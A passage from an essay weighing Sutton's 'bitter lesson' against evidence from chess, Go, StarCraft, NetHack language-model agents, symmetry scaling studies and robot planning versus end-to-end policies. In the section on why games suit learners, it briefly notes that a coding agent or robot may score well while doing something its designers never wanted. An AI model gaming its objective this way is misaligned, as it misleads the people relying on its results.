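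Stockfish's developers soon adopted learning too. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, in August 2020 they added a small neural network that estimates who is winning to their existing alpha-beta search, a method that skips lines of play a sensible opponent would never allow. They trained the network on millions of positions, each evaluated by a search of moderate depth. The team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, later supplied billions more positions, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

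Stockfish kept its hand-written function alongside the network for five releases. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes the project's documentation, puts the function about 250 Elo points behind the network, so the network should score about 81 per cent against it. The developers removed the function in the summer of 2023. According to their change note, which a chess blog reposted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), it made up roughly a quarter of the code and by then added only about 2 Elo points, enough to raise an expected score from 50 per cent to 50.3. By the end, the program used it only for nearly decided positions, where its speed outweighed its inaccuracy. In version 16.1, the Stockfish team added a second, faster network for easy positions.

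Stockfish's developers thought their old evaluation function was "probably the best of its class" and still found almost no use for it, as Sutton would predict. Learning replaced their knowledge of what a good position looks like, but they kept the alpha-beta search, along with many hand-written rules about which moves to examine less deeply. Keeping the search is consistent with Sutton's view, since search is one of the two methods he recommends.

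### Go

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its designers had trained a network to imitate moves from human games and then improved it through self-play. They also gave it hand-made features of the position and used "rollouts", in which a simple model quickly played the game to the end to help estimate who was ahead.

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, had none of these aids. It began with random moves and took only the stones on the board as input. DeepMind reported that after 36 hours of training it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and that after three days it won all 100 games against that version, using four specialised chips while the older program used 48.

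DeepMind also ran a nearly matched comparison by training a network of the same design on human games instead of self-play. The network trained on human games was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting professional players' moves. But DeepMind had the resources to train the self-play network until it became the stronger player, which took less than a day.

The imitating network did not train by self-play afterwards, however, so this experiment doesn't show that starting from human games does harm. A match involving AlphaGo Master comes closer. Master used AlphaGo Zero's learning method, but it started from human games and used hand-made features and rollouts. It lost 89 games out of 100 to a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days. Because Master had all three additions, the result doesn't show which of them made it weaker.

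AlphaGo Zero kept some hand-built structure. A Go position can be rotated and reflected in eight ways without changing the game, so the designers turned each training position into eight. AlphaZero also had to play chess, which lacks this symmetry, so it went without the extra positions. It still won 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. Using the symmetry presumably did save data, but self-play made data so easy to generate that the saving no longer mattered much.

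Other design choices mattered a great deal. DeepMind found that a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points to AlphaGo's strength, and that merging its two networks into one added about 600 more. Brooks would rightly count these changes as human ingenuity, but they relied on knowledge about training networks and hardly any about Go.

### StarCraft II

DeepMind's next large game project, AlphaStar, described in 2019, relied heavily on human play. It plays StarCraft II, in which each player runs an economy and an army in real time, sees only part of the map, and has around $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. AlphaStar first learned to imitate nearly a million recorded human games, which put it above 84 per cent of ranked players. It then trained against a league of its own past and present versions, with a penalty for straying too far from human play, and ended above 99.8 per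 cent of players.

To test how much AlphaStar depended on human games, DeepMind retrained it with less and less use of them. The version that used none was by far the weakest. The designers had used human games to help the agent explore and to keep its strategies varied. Without them, an agent that acts at random is very unlikely to build a sensible economy, and an agent that plays only against itself can settle into a few simple tricks.

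The ablation used one training budget, so the version without human games might have caught up with much more training. It is also weak evidence about hand-built structure, because AlphaStar learned human strategies from the games and nobody coded them by hand. DeepMind put this knowledge into the initial policy, as Sutton and Barto's textbook recommends.

### NetHack in 2021

Hand-written programs did much better in NetHack, a text-based game from 1987. The player has to descend about 50 levels of a dungeon, retrieve an amulet and carry it out. Each game has a new dungeon, and death is permanent.

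*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which hand-written and learned agents played the full game. Hand-written bots took the top three places. The best had a median score nearly three times that of the best neural entry, a hybrid in which hand-written rules decided when to eat, explore or fight, and a trained network handled only the fighting.

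The winning bot, AutoAscend, consisted of strategies that could interrupt one another. Combat interrupted exploration when a monster appeared, and emergency healing interrupted combat when the hero was badly hurt. The bot ate fresh, safe corpses until it was full, ate rations from its pack when it was hungry, and prayed when it was fainting from hunger, at most once every 500 turns.

Hambro and colleagues thought the hand-written bots won because their programmers could write down a plan such as "Find Minetown". A learner that chooses among 113 keys and rarely gets a reward is unlikely to discover such a plan. It was also unclear how to give a learner the advice that players had collected in the game's wiki.

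AutoAscend led, but all the agents played poorly. Its median score was 5,300, just above beginner level, while human games that end in victory average 6.98 million. The learning agents also had little computation, and one baseline that many teams could build on trained in under a day on a single graphics card. Sutton expects hand-built structure to lead at first, so a win at this scale doesn't count against his view.

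Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, tested whether scale would close the gap between neural agents and hand-written bots. They modified AutoAscend to record which strategy it was following at each moment, and trained networks on a large set of its games. Their agent used a hierarchy of actions, a better architecture and a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. It beat earlier fully neural agents by 127 per cent when it learned only from recorded games, and by 25 per cent when it could also play. Some of the improvement came from the hierarchy, which is a form of built-in structure. Scaling alone did not bring the networks level with the best hand-written bots.

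### NetHack in 2026

Language models offered a way round the problem with the wiki because they learn from what people write, but at first this helped very little. The BALROG benchmark takes the dungeon depth and experience the hero reaches in a game of NetHack and scores the game by the share of human games that go on to win from that point. In an early BALROG table for the *NetHack Learning Environment*, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57 per cent.

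In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a complete log of its actions and observations, which it could search with code, and the agent scored much higher. In one test the agent played five games in a row on the same seed, the number that fixes the game's random contents, and kept its log throughout. With GPT-5.6, the agent's best score in the five games averaged 24.5 per cent with the log and 13.5 per cent without it.

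On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. In January, Kenny had been convinced that winning would take a meticulously hand-crafted harness, and had built one with functions for finding paths and exploring. Astra instead wrote its own harness, with helper programs for tedious tasks and files for memory, and Kenny didn't write or read the code.

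| Agent | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.57% | Average over 5 seeds |
| GPT-5.2 in Kenny's hand-made harness | 12.6% | Best of 37 games |
| GPT-6 Astra without tools | 20.6% | Best of 5 games |
| GPT-5.6 with a log, first game only | 25.7% | Best of 10 games |
| GPT-5.6 with a log, five linked games | 40.8% | Best of 10 sets |
| GPT-6 Astra with a harness it wrote | Won | Third attempt |

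The harness was not the only difference between Astra's win and its result of 20.6 per cent without tools. In the winning run, Astra could also consult the game's source code, and it played a Valkyrie, one of the easier roles. One win in three attempts is also poor evidence of reliability, because an agent that wins a tenth of its games has a 27 per cent chance of winning at least one of three.

Astra used a lot of structure, but no designer fixed it in advance, so it wasn't hand-built. Astra is closer to Sutton's wish for agents that "can discover like we can", although it relied on human writing to do so.

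Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, argue that bots and language models have both won only narrowly, with lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles. They work for Antithesis, a software-testing company, and say that its search tool can find a winning path on nearly 80 per cent of seeds within five minutes. This is the company's claim about its own product, and the task is different because a search can discard every path on which the hero dies, whereas Astra had one life per attempt.

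A language-model agent has now done what no entry in 2021 came close to doing. None of these results uses the 2021 measure, median score across all the roles, so they don't show that Astra would beat AutoAscend in an average game. Vladislav Kurenkov of the Russian research institute AIRI has started an open project to solve NetHack. He told Kommersant, in the Russian-language interview *Открытый код — то, что остается после закрытого ИИ*, that hunger was the second most common cause of death among his team's bots, because the bots had failed to plan for food thousands of turns earlier.

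### Why games suit learners

In 2021 NetHack would have been a good example for Sutton's critics, but by late 2026 it no longer was. The verdict therefore depends on when someone compiles the list of cases and which cases they choose. This can favor either side. Hand-written programs may still lead in some fields only because nobody has yet spent enough on learning there, while fields where learning failed without attracting attention are unlikely to become famous cases.

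A game is also its own fast and exact simulator. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a program that learned the card game Slay the Spire from scratch in the style of AlphaZero and won 90 of 100 test games. It trained for about a month on one desktop computer and played 13.8 million games, more than five per second. An individual could afford enough training for a game like this one, although Brooks worried that learning at the largest scale was too expensive for individuals.

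In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained an agent from scratch to play Craftax, another dungeon game. The agent got 71 per cent of the maximum reward after 20 billion steps. A robot that took one step a second would need about 630 years to collect that much experience. AlphaZero's success is therefore weak evidence about how to build a robot's walking controller, unless the controller can be trained in a simulator, and the ground is much harder to simulate than a chessboard.

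Mistakes in a simulator also do little harm. Kurenkov compared permanent death in NetHack to the mistakes that make people hesitate to let an AI agent work on their computers, such as deleting the wrong file or sending the wrong email. But when a NetHack hero dies, the researcher loses only some time. And a game has a clear result that the learner can train on. For a household robot or a coding agent, someone has to decide what counts as success, and the agent may score well while doing something its designers never wanted.

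The best game programs kept some structure even under these favourable conditions. AlphaZero used the exact rules of the game to look ahead with a tree search. Its successor, MuZero, learned to predict the effects of moves but kept the tree search. Tree search is a general method, so it fits Sutton's advice better than AutoAscend's rules about corpses do. The record in games is therefore not a reason to remove all structure.

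### Whether language models fit the lesson

Language models support Sutton's view of hand-built structure, because their abilities were learned. The dispute is over whether learning from human text is also a form of reliance on human knowledge that will eventually be outcompeted.

Sutton believes that learning and scale outcompete hand-built structure. Besides raising the risk of lock-in, he argued to Patel that a prior has to be a guess about something that experience can check. A reinforcement learner can check its guesses because some actions bring more reward than others. A language model learns what a person would say next, but when it talks to someone, it gets no feedback on what it should have said. Sutton concludes that its knowledge isn't a prior for anything. He also thinks the world is too big for an agent to be taught everything in advance, so it has to keep learning about the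 particular people and places it meets.

Patel replied that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, is a general method. Many people cite Sutton's essay in favour of pretraining because they see it as the only scalable way found so far to use vast computation to learn about the world. He also argued that a pretrained model gets some answers right from the start, so reinforcement learning has something to reward. Models trained this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves.

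A small calculation supports Patel's point about the value of a good start. Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps in a row and the agent gets a reward only at the end. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right succeeds once in $10^{20}$ attempts, so in practice it never gets a reward to learn from. If pretraining raises the chance to eight in ten, it succeeds about once in 87 attempts. Learning from scratch is easier in Go, because one side wins whenever a beginner plays a copy of itself, and every game therefore gives some information about which moves were better.

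This may be why AlphaGo Zero did better without human games, while AlphaStar did much worse without them. In Go, experience was easy to generate and informative from the start. A robot, or an agent that runs a business, gathers experience slowly and rarely succeeds at first, so StarCraft is the closer comparison.

Patel's example also weakens Sutton's technical argument. If a checker grades the finished proof, the pretrained model has a goal and a ground truth, and what it learned from text becomes a prior that experience can correct. Sutton's argument is stronger for tasks where nobody can check the result.

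In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel accepted some of Sutton's criticisms, including that language models don't learn continually. But he held that imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning and complements it. He expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first, and then to build successors that fit Sutton's vision. If he is right, learning from human text would be a step towards learning from experience, and both men could claim to have been right.

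An experimenter could test part of this by training the same agent from experience with and without pretraining, at several training budgets. If Sutton is right, the agent without pretraining will eventually overtake the other and stay ahead. If both reach the same level and the pretrained agent only gets there sooner, the human knowledge from pretraining did no lasting harm.

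## Experiments that vary data and model size

Researchers have compared systems with and without hand-built structure at several scales, mostly in physics, image recognition and robotics, using simpler kinds of structure than those in agents. These comparisons can show the scale at which systems without the structure overtake those with it, or at least that this doesn't happen within the range tested.

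### Reading a scaling curve

A network's error often falls as a power law in the computation $C$ that goes into training it:

$$L(C) = A\,C^{-\gamma}$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. The constant $A$ sets its level, and the exponent $\gamma$ sets its slope.

Suppose a piece of structure halves $A$ and leaves $\gamma$ at 0.2. The structured model then has half the error at every computation budget, and the unstructured one needs $2^{1/0.2} = 32$ times as much computation to match it. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same money will buy 32 times as much after ten years. But the structured model benefits from cheaper computation too, so its error stays lower whenever both models use the same amount.

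A change of slope, by contrast, makes the gap between the models grow or shrink with computation. If structure raises $\gamma$ from 0.20 to 0.25, its advantage doubles with every millionfold increase in computation. If it halves $A$ but lowers $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 0.20, the unstructured model catches up after a millionfold increase and then pulls ahead, as the bitter lesson predicts. An experiment that covered only the first thousandfold increase would find the structured model ahead throughout, but its advantage would shrink from a factor of 2 to 1.4. Whether the gap is closing therefore matters more in such an experiment than which model is ahead.

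The lines can also bend. In the earlier two-curve example, the structured learner's error could never fall below 0.08, so its line would flatten as it approached that value.

### Built-in symmetry

If you give a molecule a quarter turn, the force on each atom turns with it. A force that pointed east now points north, with the same strength. A network is equivariant if its outputs change with its inputs in this way, whatever weights it has learned. In symbols, $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$ for every input $x$ and every change $g$ in some group, such as the rotations.

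An ordinary network can learn the same regularity, at least approximately, from examples. Designers often help it with data augmentation, adding randomly rotated copies of each example with the answers rotated to match. Augmentation also relies on a person knowing the symmetry, but it puts that knowledge in the data, so the network's outputs can still violate the symmetry.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. Given simulated solid objects at two moments as they fell and collided, each network predicted their positions at a third. The data came from 400,000 simulated sequences with three to ten objects each.

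In one series of runs, Brehmer and colleagues varied the training computation from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. Both networks followed power laws, and the equivariant one led by a similar factor at every budget. Training data was practically unlimited, so a shortage of examples can't explain the lead. They suggest that the equivariant network starts with a smaller set of possible functions and so needs fewer training steps to find a good one.

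In another series, they fixed the computation at $10^{18}$ operations and varied the number of distinct training tokens from 2 million to 200 billion. The equivariant network made better use of small datasets, but augmentation largely closed that gap when the ordinary network could make enough passes through the data. So augmentation can replace built-in symmetry when data is scarce. It doesn't obviously help with the gap in the first series, where the ordinary network already had all the fresh data it could use.

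The equivariant network's lead is smaller in practice than on the graph. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. The ordinary transformer also had plenty of hand-built structure, so the experiment compares two amounts of structure. The transformer ignored the order of its inputs, reserved half of its attention for faces of the same object, and moved each object as a rigid whole. Enforcing rigidity improved the results substantially in early tests.

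Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, which chemists otherwise calculate with computationally intensive quantum mechanics. They used up to 34 million training examples and compared an unconstrained network with three that build in rotational symmetry to different degrees. The networks with richer symmetric representations had better scaling exponents, so their lead grew as computation increased, whether it was measured in theoretical operations or in hours on identical hardware.

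They also tried to give the unconstrained network the symmetry without building it in. Penalizing the network for breaking the symmetry during training didn't provide the same benefit. Averaging predictions over several orientations of a molecule improved the level of the scaling curve but not its slope, and the improvement soon ran out. When they trained for many passes over the data, the unconstrained network needed data augmentation to avoid overfitting.

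It is less clear that symmetry caused the steeper slopes. The four networks also differ in how many atoms they consider at once and how many layers they can use well. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh made a cleaner comparison within their most elaborate architecture, where raising the order of the geometric features from two to four improved the exponent. But all of those versions are equivariant, so the comparison shows that a richer symmetric representation helps but doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry itself. The models were also small, because each had to fit on a single graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory.

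Neither study found a crossover. Learning theory predicts none when the built-in assumption is correct, and rotational symmetry is exactly correct for molecules and for falling blocks, provided the direction of gravity rotates with the scene. Few of the assumptions that designers build into agents are exactly correct, so these results offer little support for a typical planner or workflow. The range of compute was also limited, since outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around a million times the most that Brehmer and colleagues used.

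Researchers have left out hand-built structure in some systems and added it in others. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 program for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, used data augmentation instead of an equivariant architecture. *The Illusion of Replacement* describes protein researchers who began with models of amino-acid sequences alone, found them insufficient, and added tokens that encode three-dimensional shape. Chemists similarly added graph-based tools to text-based models that did not reliably track rings and branches.

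### Convolution and vision transformers

Convolution builds in assumptions that are less exact than rotational symmetry. It treats all positions in an image alike, which is mostly right, and combines nearby pixels before distant ones, which is often a good idea.

In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and lets each patch exchange information with every other from the first layer. They trained it and a convolutional network that used a similar amount of computation on subsets of a private collection of 300 million labelled images. The vision transformer did much worse than the convolutional network with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. This is one of the clearest experimental examples of the bitter lesson.

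The crossover point depended on the training method. Within months, researchers at Facebook used heavy augmentation and other adjustments to train a vision transformer on ImageNet, a public collection with only 1.3 million training images. They reached 83 per cent accuracy, compared with about 78 per cent for a similar model in Google's paper. In effect, they replaced built-in structure with knowledge about which changes to an image don't matter.

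In 2023 researchers at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, using up to 110,000 chip-hours of computation. The networks matched the accuracy reported for vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. Much of the transformers' apparent lead probably came from larger training runs.

This history doesn't fit either side's account very well. Brooks estimated that learning without convolution would take many orders of magnitude more computation, yet the vision transformer overtook convolutional networks at a scale that a large company could already afford. It retains a little of convolution's structure, because it processes every patch with the same weights. Sutton's third step would suggest that convolution held back further progress, but there is no sign of this at four billion images.

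### When robot demonstrations are scarce

No dataset of 90 million robot demonstrations is available to download, because a person usually has to guide the robot through each one. A robot policy therefore often has to learn a task from a few dozen examples. In theory, hand-built structure should help most when data is this scarce.

Dian Wang and colleagues tested this in *Equivariant Diffusion Policy* (2024). They modified a diffusion policy, which produces a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one, so that when the scene rotates about a vertical axis, the movement rotates with it. With 100 demonstrations for each of 12 simulated tasks, this equivariant policy's average success rate was 21.9 percentage points higher than the ordinary policy's.

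A designer can also make up for scarce demonstrations by using a model pretrained on a lot of other data. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested backbones with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, pretrained on images and text. They froze each backbone and trained a new network, with the same design each time, to turn its output into robot movements. The success rates below, in per cent, come from two suites of simulated tabletop tasks. Goal tests whether the robot follows the instruction, and Long requires several steps in a row.

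| Demonstrations per task | Goal, 2B | Goal, 552B | Long, 2B | Long, 552B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4 | 77.4 | 24.0 | 62.2 |
| 10 | 55.0 | 87.8 | 56.0 | 75.0 |
| 25 | 85.2 | 97.6 | 69.6 | 84.6 |
| 50 | 85.6 | 95.4 | 82.4 | 86.8 |

The largest backbone did better on the Goal suite with 10 demonstrations than the smallest did with 50. With 5 demonstrations, it led the smallest by 38 points on both the Goal and Long suites. With 50, its lead fell to 10 points on Goal and 4 on Long. Yu and colleagues conclude that rich pretrained representations help most when robot data are scarce.

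Part of that narrowing is a ceiling effect. On Goal, the large backbone failed about a third as often as the small one with both five and fifty demonstrations. Its lead in points shrank because by then neither system had many failures left to remove. On RoboCasa, a harder set of simulated kitchen tasks, the lead over the best smaller backbone grew from 5 points with 30 demonstrations to 9 with 100. So a large backbone can still help well after data stop being scarce.

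Size may also not be the whole explanation, because the 552-billion-parameter model comes from a different family from the smaller ones and received more than twice as many tokens per observation. When Yu and colleagues changed the objects and scenes after training, the largest model succeeded 45 per cent of the time, compared with at most 31 per cent for the others. But among the smaller models, a 32-billion-parameter backbone succeeded less often than its 2-billion-parameter relative, at 23 per cent compared with 29 per cent.

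Pretraining choices can also make up for missing data. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a backbone called VLAct, which was pretrained on several types of robot before it was trained on any data from the humanoid used in the test. With 20 per cent of the humanoid's training data, VLAct succeeded 49.5 per cent of the time, while NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 reached 47.6 per cent with all of it. VLAct's designers made several choices by hand, including freezing the lower half of the language model during pretraining and deciding which movements of different robots should count as the same action, such as opening a gripper.

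In these experiments, the large backbone provided some of the benefit that built-in symmetry gave the diffusion policy. Yu and colleagues didn't test a symmetric policy, so we can't tell from their results whether symmetry or scale works better, or whether a large backbone would also gain anything from symmetry. The large backbone needed four high-end graphics cards to run, while the others needed one.

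### Collecting more robot data

The other option is to collect the data. The Chinese company Xiaomi recorded over 100,000 hours of people doing tasks with handheld grippers, which can be used almost anywhere without a robot. It pretrained *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a vision-language-action model (VLA), on these recordings, then trained it further on data mostly from real robots.

The company's data-scaling experiment used only about 20,000 of those hours because of the cost of computation. Researchers pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on different fractions of this data and gave every version the same further training. They then tested each version on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in places that were not in its training data.

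| Hours of pretraining on movements | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 | 53% |
| About 10,000 | 69% |
| About 20,000 | 75% |

The failure rate fell from 47 to 31 to 25 per cent as the data grew, which is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes with a slope of about 0.3. Each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the remaining failures. The last doubling lowered the failure rate by only 6 points, but that was as large a share of the remaining failures as earlier doublings removed. On this trend, halving the failures takes about ten times as much data.

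Larger models also succeeded more often. With all 20,000 hours of data, the success rate was 61 per cent for the smallest version, at about 2 billion parameters, 75 per cent at 5 billion and 79 per cent at 10 billion. Model size affected the prediction of movements less than the amount of data did, so Xiaomi's researchers think data were the main bottleneck.

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper source of data, first-person video of people using their hands. They kept the robot data fixed and varied the amount of this video from 1 to 100 per cent of about 1,850 hours, both for a VLA and for a world-action model, which predicts future video along with the robot's movements.

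With a hundred times as much human data, errors in predicting where the robot's wrist would move fell by 10 to 20 per cent, but errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently. After further training on a simulated humanoid, the success rate rose from 38.3 to 43.8 per cent for the VLA and from 39.6 to 45.4 per cent for the world-action model. Each rate comes from 240 trials, so either gain could be due to chance, though that is somewhat less likely because both models improved by similar amounts.

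The variety of human data sources seems to have mattered much more than the amount of data. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a mixture of human sources with a similar amount of data from a single source, wrist errors were 2.8 to 5.7 times as large. They caution that the comparison also changed the robot supervision, so variety may not account for the whole difference.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, found that pooling training data from different robots often made a policy worse. They recommend describing each movement relative to the robot's gripper instead of the room, a hand-built choice that they say helps skills transfer between machines. Pretraining on many robots raised average success by 2.6 points with this format and lowered it by 0.9 points with the equivalent room-based one. But the choice of format matters less in these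 results than their recommendation suggests. The pretrained policies all finished within about two points of one another, and when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, the policy with the best score had no robot pretraining.

All these projects rely on some hand-built format for actions. Most of the experiments hold that format fixed, so they measure the effect of more data on a structured system and provide little evidence about how the same system would perform without the structure.

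### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics, doubts that robot data can be collected fast enough. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) argues that robotics has nothing like the data used to train large language models. In his abstract for a talk at NYU, he estimates that the words and images used to train a vision-language model amount to about 100,000 years of human time.

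A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If a token is three quarters of a word and a person reads 240 words a minute without stopping, reading them all would take

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{240 \times 525{,}960} \approx 89{,}000 \text{ years}$$

where 525,960 is the number of minutes in a year. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours come to 11.4 years, so its collection would have to grow nearly 9,000-fold to reach Goldberg's figure. Ten thousand robots working day and night would need ten years to do it.

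The comparison shows how much more text there is than robot data, but not how much robot data a robot needs. A robot with a pretrained backbone already has some useful knowledge, and varied data is more useful per hour than repetitive data. As a crude estimate from the trend in Xiaomi's results, reducing failures from 25 per cent to 1 per cent at a slope of 0.3 would take about 46,000 times the 20,000 hours already used, or roughly 104,000 years. This is close to Goldberg's number only by coincidence, and it extrapolates much too far from three data points. With a slope of 0.35, the estimate drops to about 23,000 years, and larger models or practice on the robot itself could reduce it further. But if the trend is even roughly right, reliability would require far more data than anyone has collected.

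Goldberg proposes using "good old-fashioned engineering" to make robots useful enough for customers to buy, then collecting data as they work. A hand-built planner, such as the one in the TiPToP system, could make a robot useful before it has any demonstrations to learn from. This is compatible with most of Sutton's argument, since built-in knowledge would help in the short term and make it possible to collect the data that might later replace it.

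Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded the company Physical Intelligence, argues in his essay *Sporks of AGI* that simulations, videos of people and recordings from handheld grippers are poor substitutes for data from real robots. To use these substitutes, people have to decide things like how a human hand corresponds to a robot's, or which parts of the world a simulator should include. Those decisions are hand-built structure hidden in the data, and they limit the learner to behaviour that the substitute and the real robot have in common.

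Levine argues that the limit gets tighter as models improve. A stronger model is better at distinguishing substitute data from real data, so it is more likely to learn them as separate subjects and apply less of what it learns from one to the other. A designer can hide the differences, for example by concealing whether a hand is human, but this also removes information the model could use. Levine would still accept substitute data as a supplement to real data.

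One reader of the essay objected that tennis players develop much of their skill in drills and then adapt to real matches, so the useful question is how much real data a robot needs. Another thought simulators might improve as fast as models learn to recognise them, and suggested testing whether performance falls as the share of synthetic data rises.

The scaling experiments give Levine's prediction mixed support. Handheld grippers are one of the substitutes he warns about, and Xiaomi's results improved steadily with more gripper data. But every version then trained on real robots, so the recordings served as the supplement he allows. In EgoStudy, more human data brought the VLA's internal representations of human and robot scenes closer together, whereas Levine would expect a capable model to represent them separately. Increasing the VLA's backbone from 4 to 8 billion parameters also didn't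 reduce the benefit of human data. But the world-action model's representations didn't converge in the same way, and two backbone sizes cover little of the range over which Levine expects the problem to grow.

Brooks is more pessimistic about robot hands. In a 2025 essay, he argued that humanoid robots won't learn dexterity from video because video leaves out touch. No comparable collection of touch data exists, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He also repeated his older point that learning succeeded in speech and vision only after people had engineered a good way to present the raw signal.

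EgoStudy's finger results are what Brooks would expect, although Yuan and colleagues suspect they stem from errors in the finger positions estimated from video and from differences between human and robot hands. Other results suggest that vision without touch can be enough for some tasks. In ScaleVLA, Yu and colleagues had a two-armed robot plug in a phone charger, guided by three cameras. It succeeded in nine of ten trials with the largest backbone and four of ten with a 2-billion-parameter one. A smaller model that had already trained on large amounts of robot data succeeded in eight. That robot had simple grippers, however. On a simulated assembly task with dexterous hands and fully randomised scenes, none of the backbones succeeded more than 1.3 per cent of the time.

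## Robot experiments that compare planned and end-to-end systems

The experiments on robot data varied the amount of training data and mostly did not change the policy's hand-built parts. To measure how much those parts help, researchers have to give the same tasks to robots that plan and to robots that map images directly to movements. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with robot arms that pick up and place objects.

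### How TiPToP plans

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that uses task and motion planning to follow written instructions. In the main example, someone asks the robot to serve peanut butter crackers on each of two trays, but a soft-drink can blocks one of the two cracker packets.

The robot first takes one stereo picture with a camera on its wrist. One network estimates how far away each point is, and another proposes ways to grasp the objects. Meanwhile, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model, locates the objects, distinguishes the peanut butter crackers from the other snacks, and turns the instruction into a symbolic goal of one packet on each tray. Another network outlines each object in the image. TiPToP combines these results into a 3D scene that represents each object as a convex shape around its visible points.

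The planner then lists possible sequences of steps, such as picking up a packet and placing it on a tray. For each sequence, it tries many grasps, positions and arm poses at once, and adjusts them to avoid collisions and unstable placements. In the example, the can blocks every grasp on one packet, so the shortest sequences fail. The planner then tries a longer sequence that first moves the can aside, and works out the arm's exact path.

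Finally, a controller moves the arm along this path, staying within about 5 millimetres of it even at high speed. The robot doesn't look at the scene again, so if a packet slips out of the gripper, the arm keeps following the path without it.

People wrote the planner, its list of possible steps and the controller, and can extend all three by hand. Shen and colleagues added a skill for wiping a whiteboard in less than a day. Moving the system to a different make of arm took two or three hours, because that arm already had a controller.

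TiPToP's perception, however, depends on large-scale learning. Shakey, an early robot that planned with symbols, needed people to write its model of the world by hand. TiPToP gets its model from large pretrained networks, none of which Shen and colleagues trained themselves. They write that the system needs no robot training data, meaning that nobody has to collect demonstrations for it, but the network that proposes grasps still had to learn about grasping during its own training. Learning has therefore replaced hand-written vision in TiPToP, much as it replaced the hand-written evaluation function in Stockfish, while both programs still use search.

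### TiPToP's results

The main comparison was with π0.5-DROID, a vision-language-action model (VLA) fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations. The model repeatedly processes new camera images as the arm moves and outputs short sequences of movements. Both systems received the same instructions and starting positions in 28 tabletop scenes, five of them simulated.

| Type of task | Scenes | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
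|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5 | 22 of 40 (55%) | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| With distracting objects | 8 | 27 of 45 (60%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Needs interpretation | 8 | 26 of 40 (65%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Several steps | 7 | 23 of 40 (58%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| All | 28 | 98 of 165 (59%) | 55 of 165 (33%) |

A task that needs interpretation might involve picking out the largest toy, or putting a toy on the plate of a similar colour. TiPToP's success rate hardly changed across task types, while the VLA's dropped steeply once a task involved more than moving one obvious object. Shen and colleagues also timed both systems in six scenes, counting only successful trials. TiPToP was faster in five scenes and equally fast in the sixth.

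The VLA did better in six scenes. In one, the robot had to put a banana in a bin, and the VLA succeeded in nine of ten trials while TiPToP failed every time. TiPToP modeled the banana as a convex shape, which filled in its hollow side, so the planner was working with the wrong shape. In another scene, with red cubes, the VLA succeeded in all five trials and TiPToP in one, because the VLA could try again after a slipped grasp.

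Shen and colleagues also ran 173 separate trials to find out which part of TiPToP caused each failure. Of the 55 failures, 31 came from bad grasps, 13 from wrong object shapes, six from the vision-language model and five from the planner. Planning was therefore rarely the cause, and most failures came from grasping, which a robot could retry if it looked again. It is hard to trace an end-to-end policy's failures to separate parts in this way.

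The second test was MolmoSpaces, a public benchmark of simulated household tasks. Shen and colleagues ran its nine picking and placing tasks for 1,000 episodes each. TiPToP succeeded in 46.1 per cent of episodes, more than any other system that had not trained on data like the benchmark's. The next best, a VLA called WALL-OSS-0.5, succeeded in 41.3 per cent, and π0.5-DROID in 13.6 per cent.

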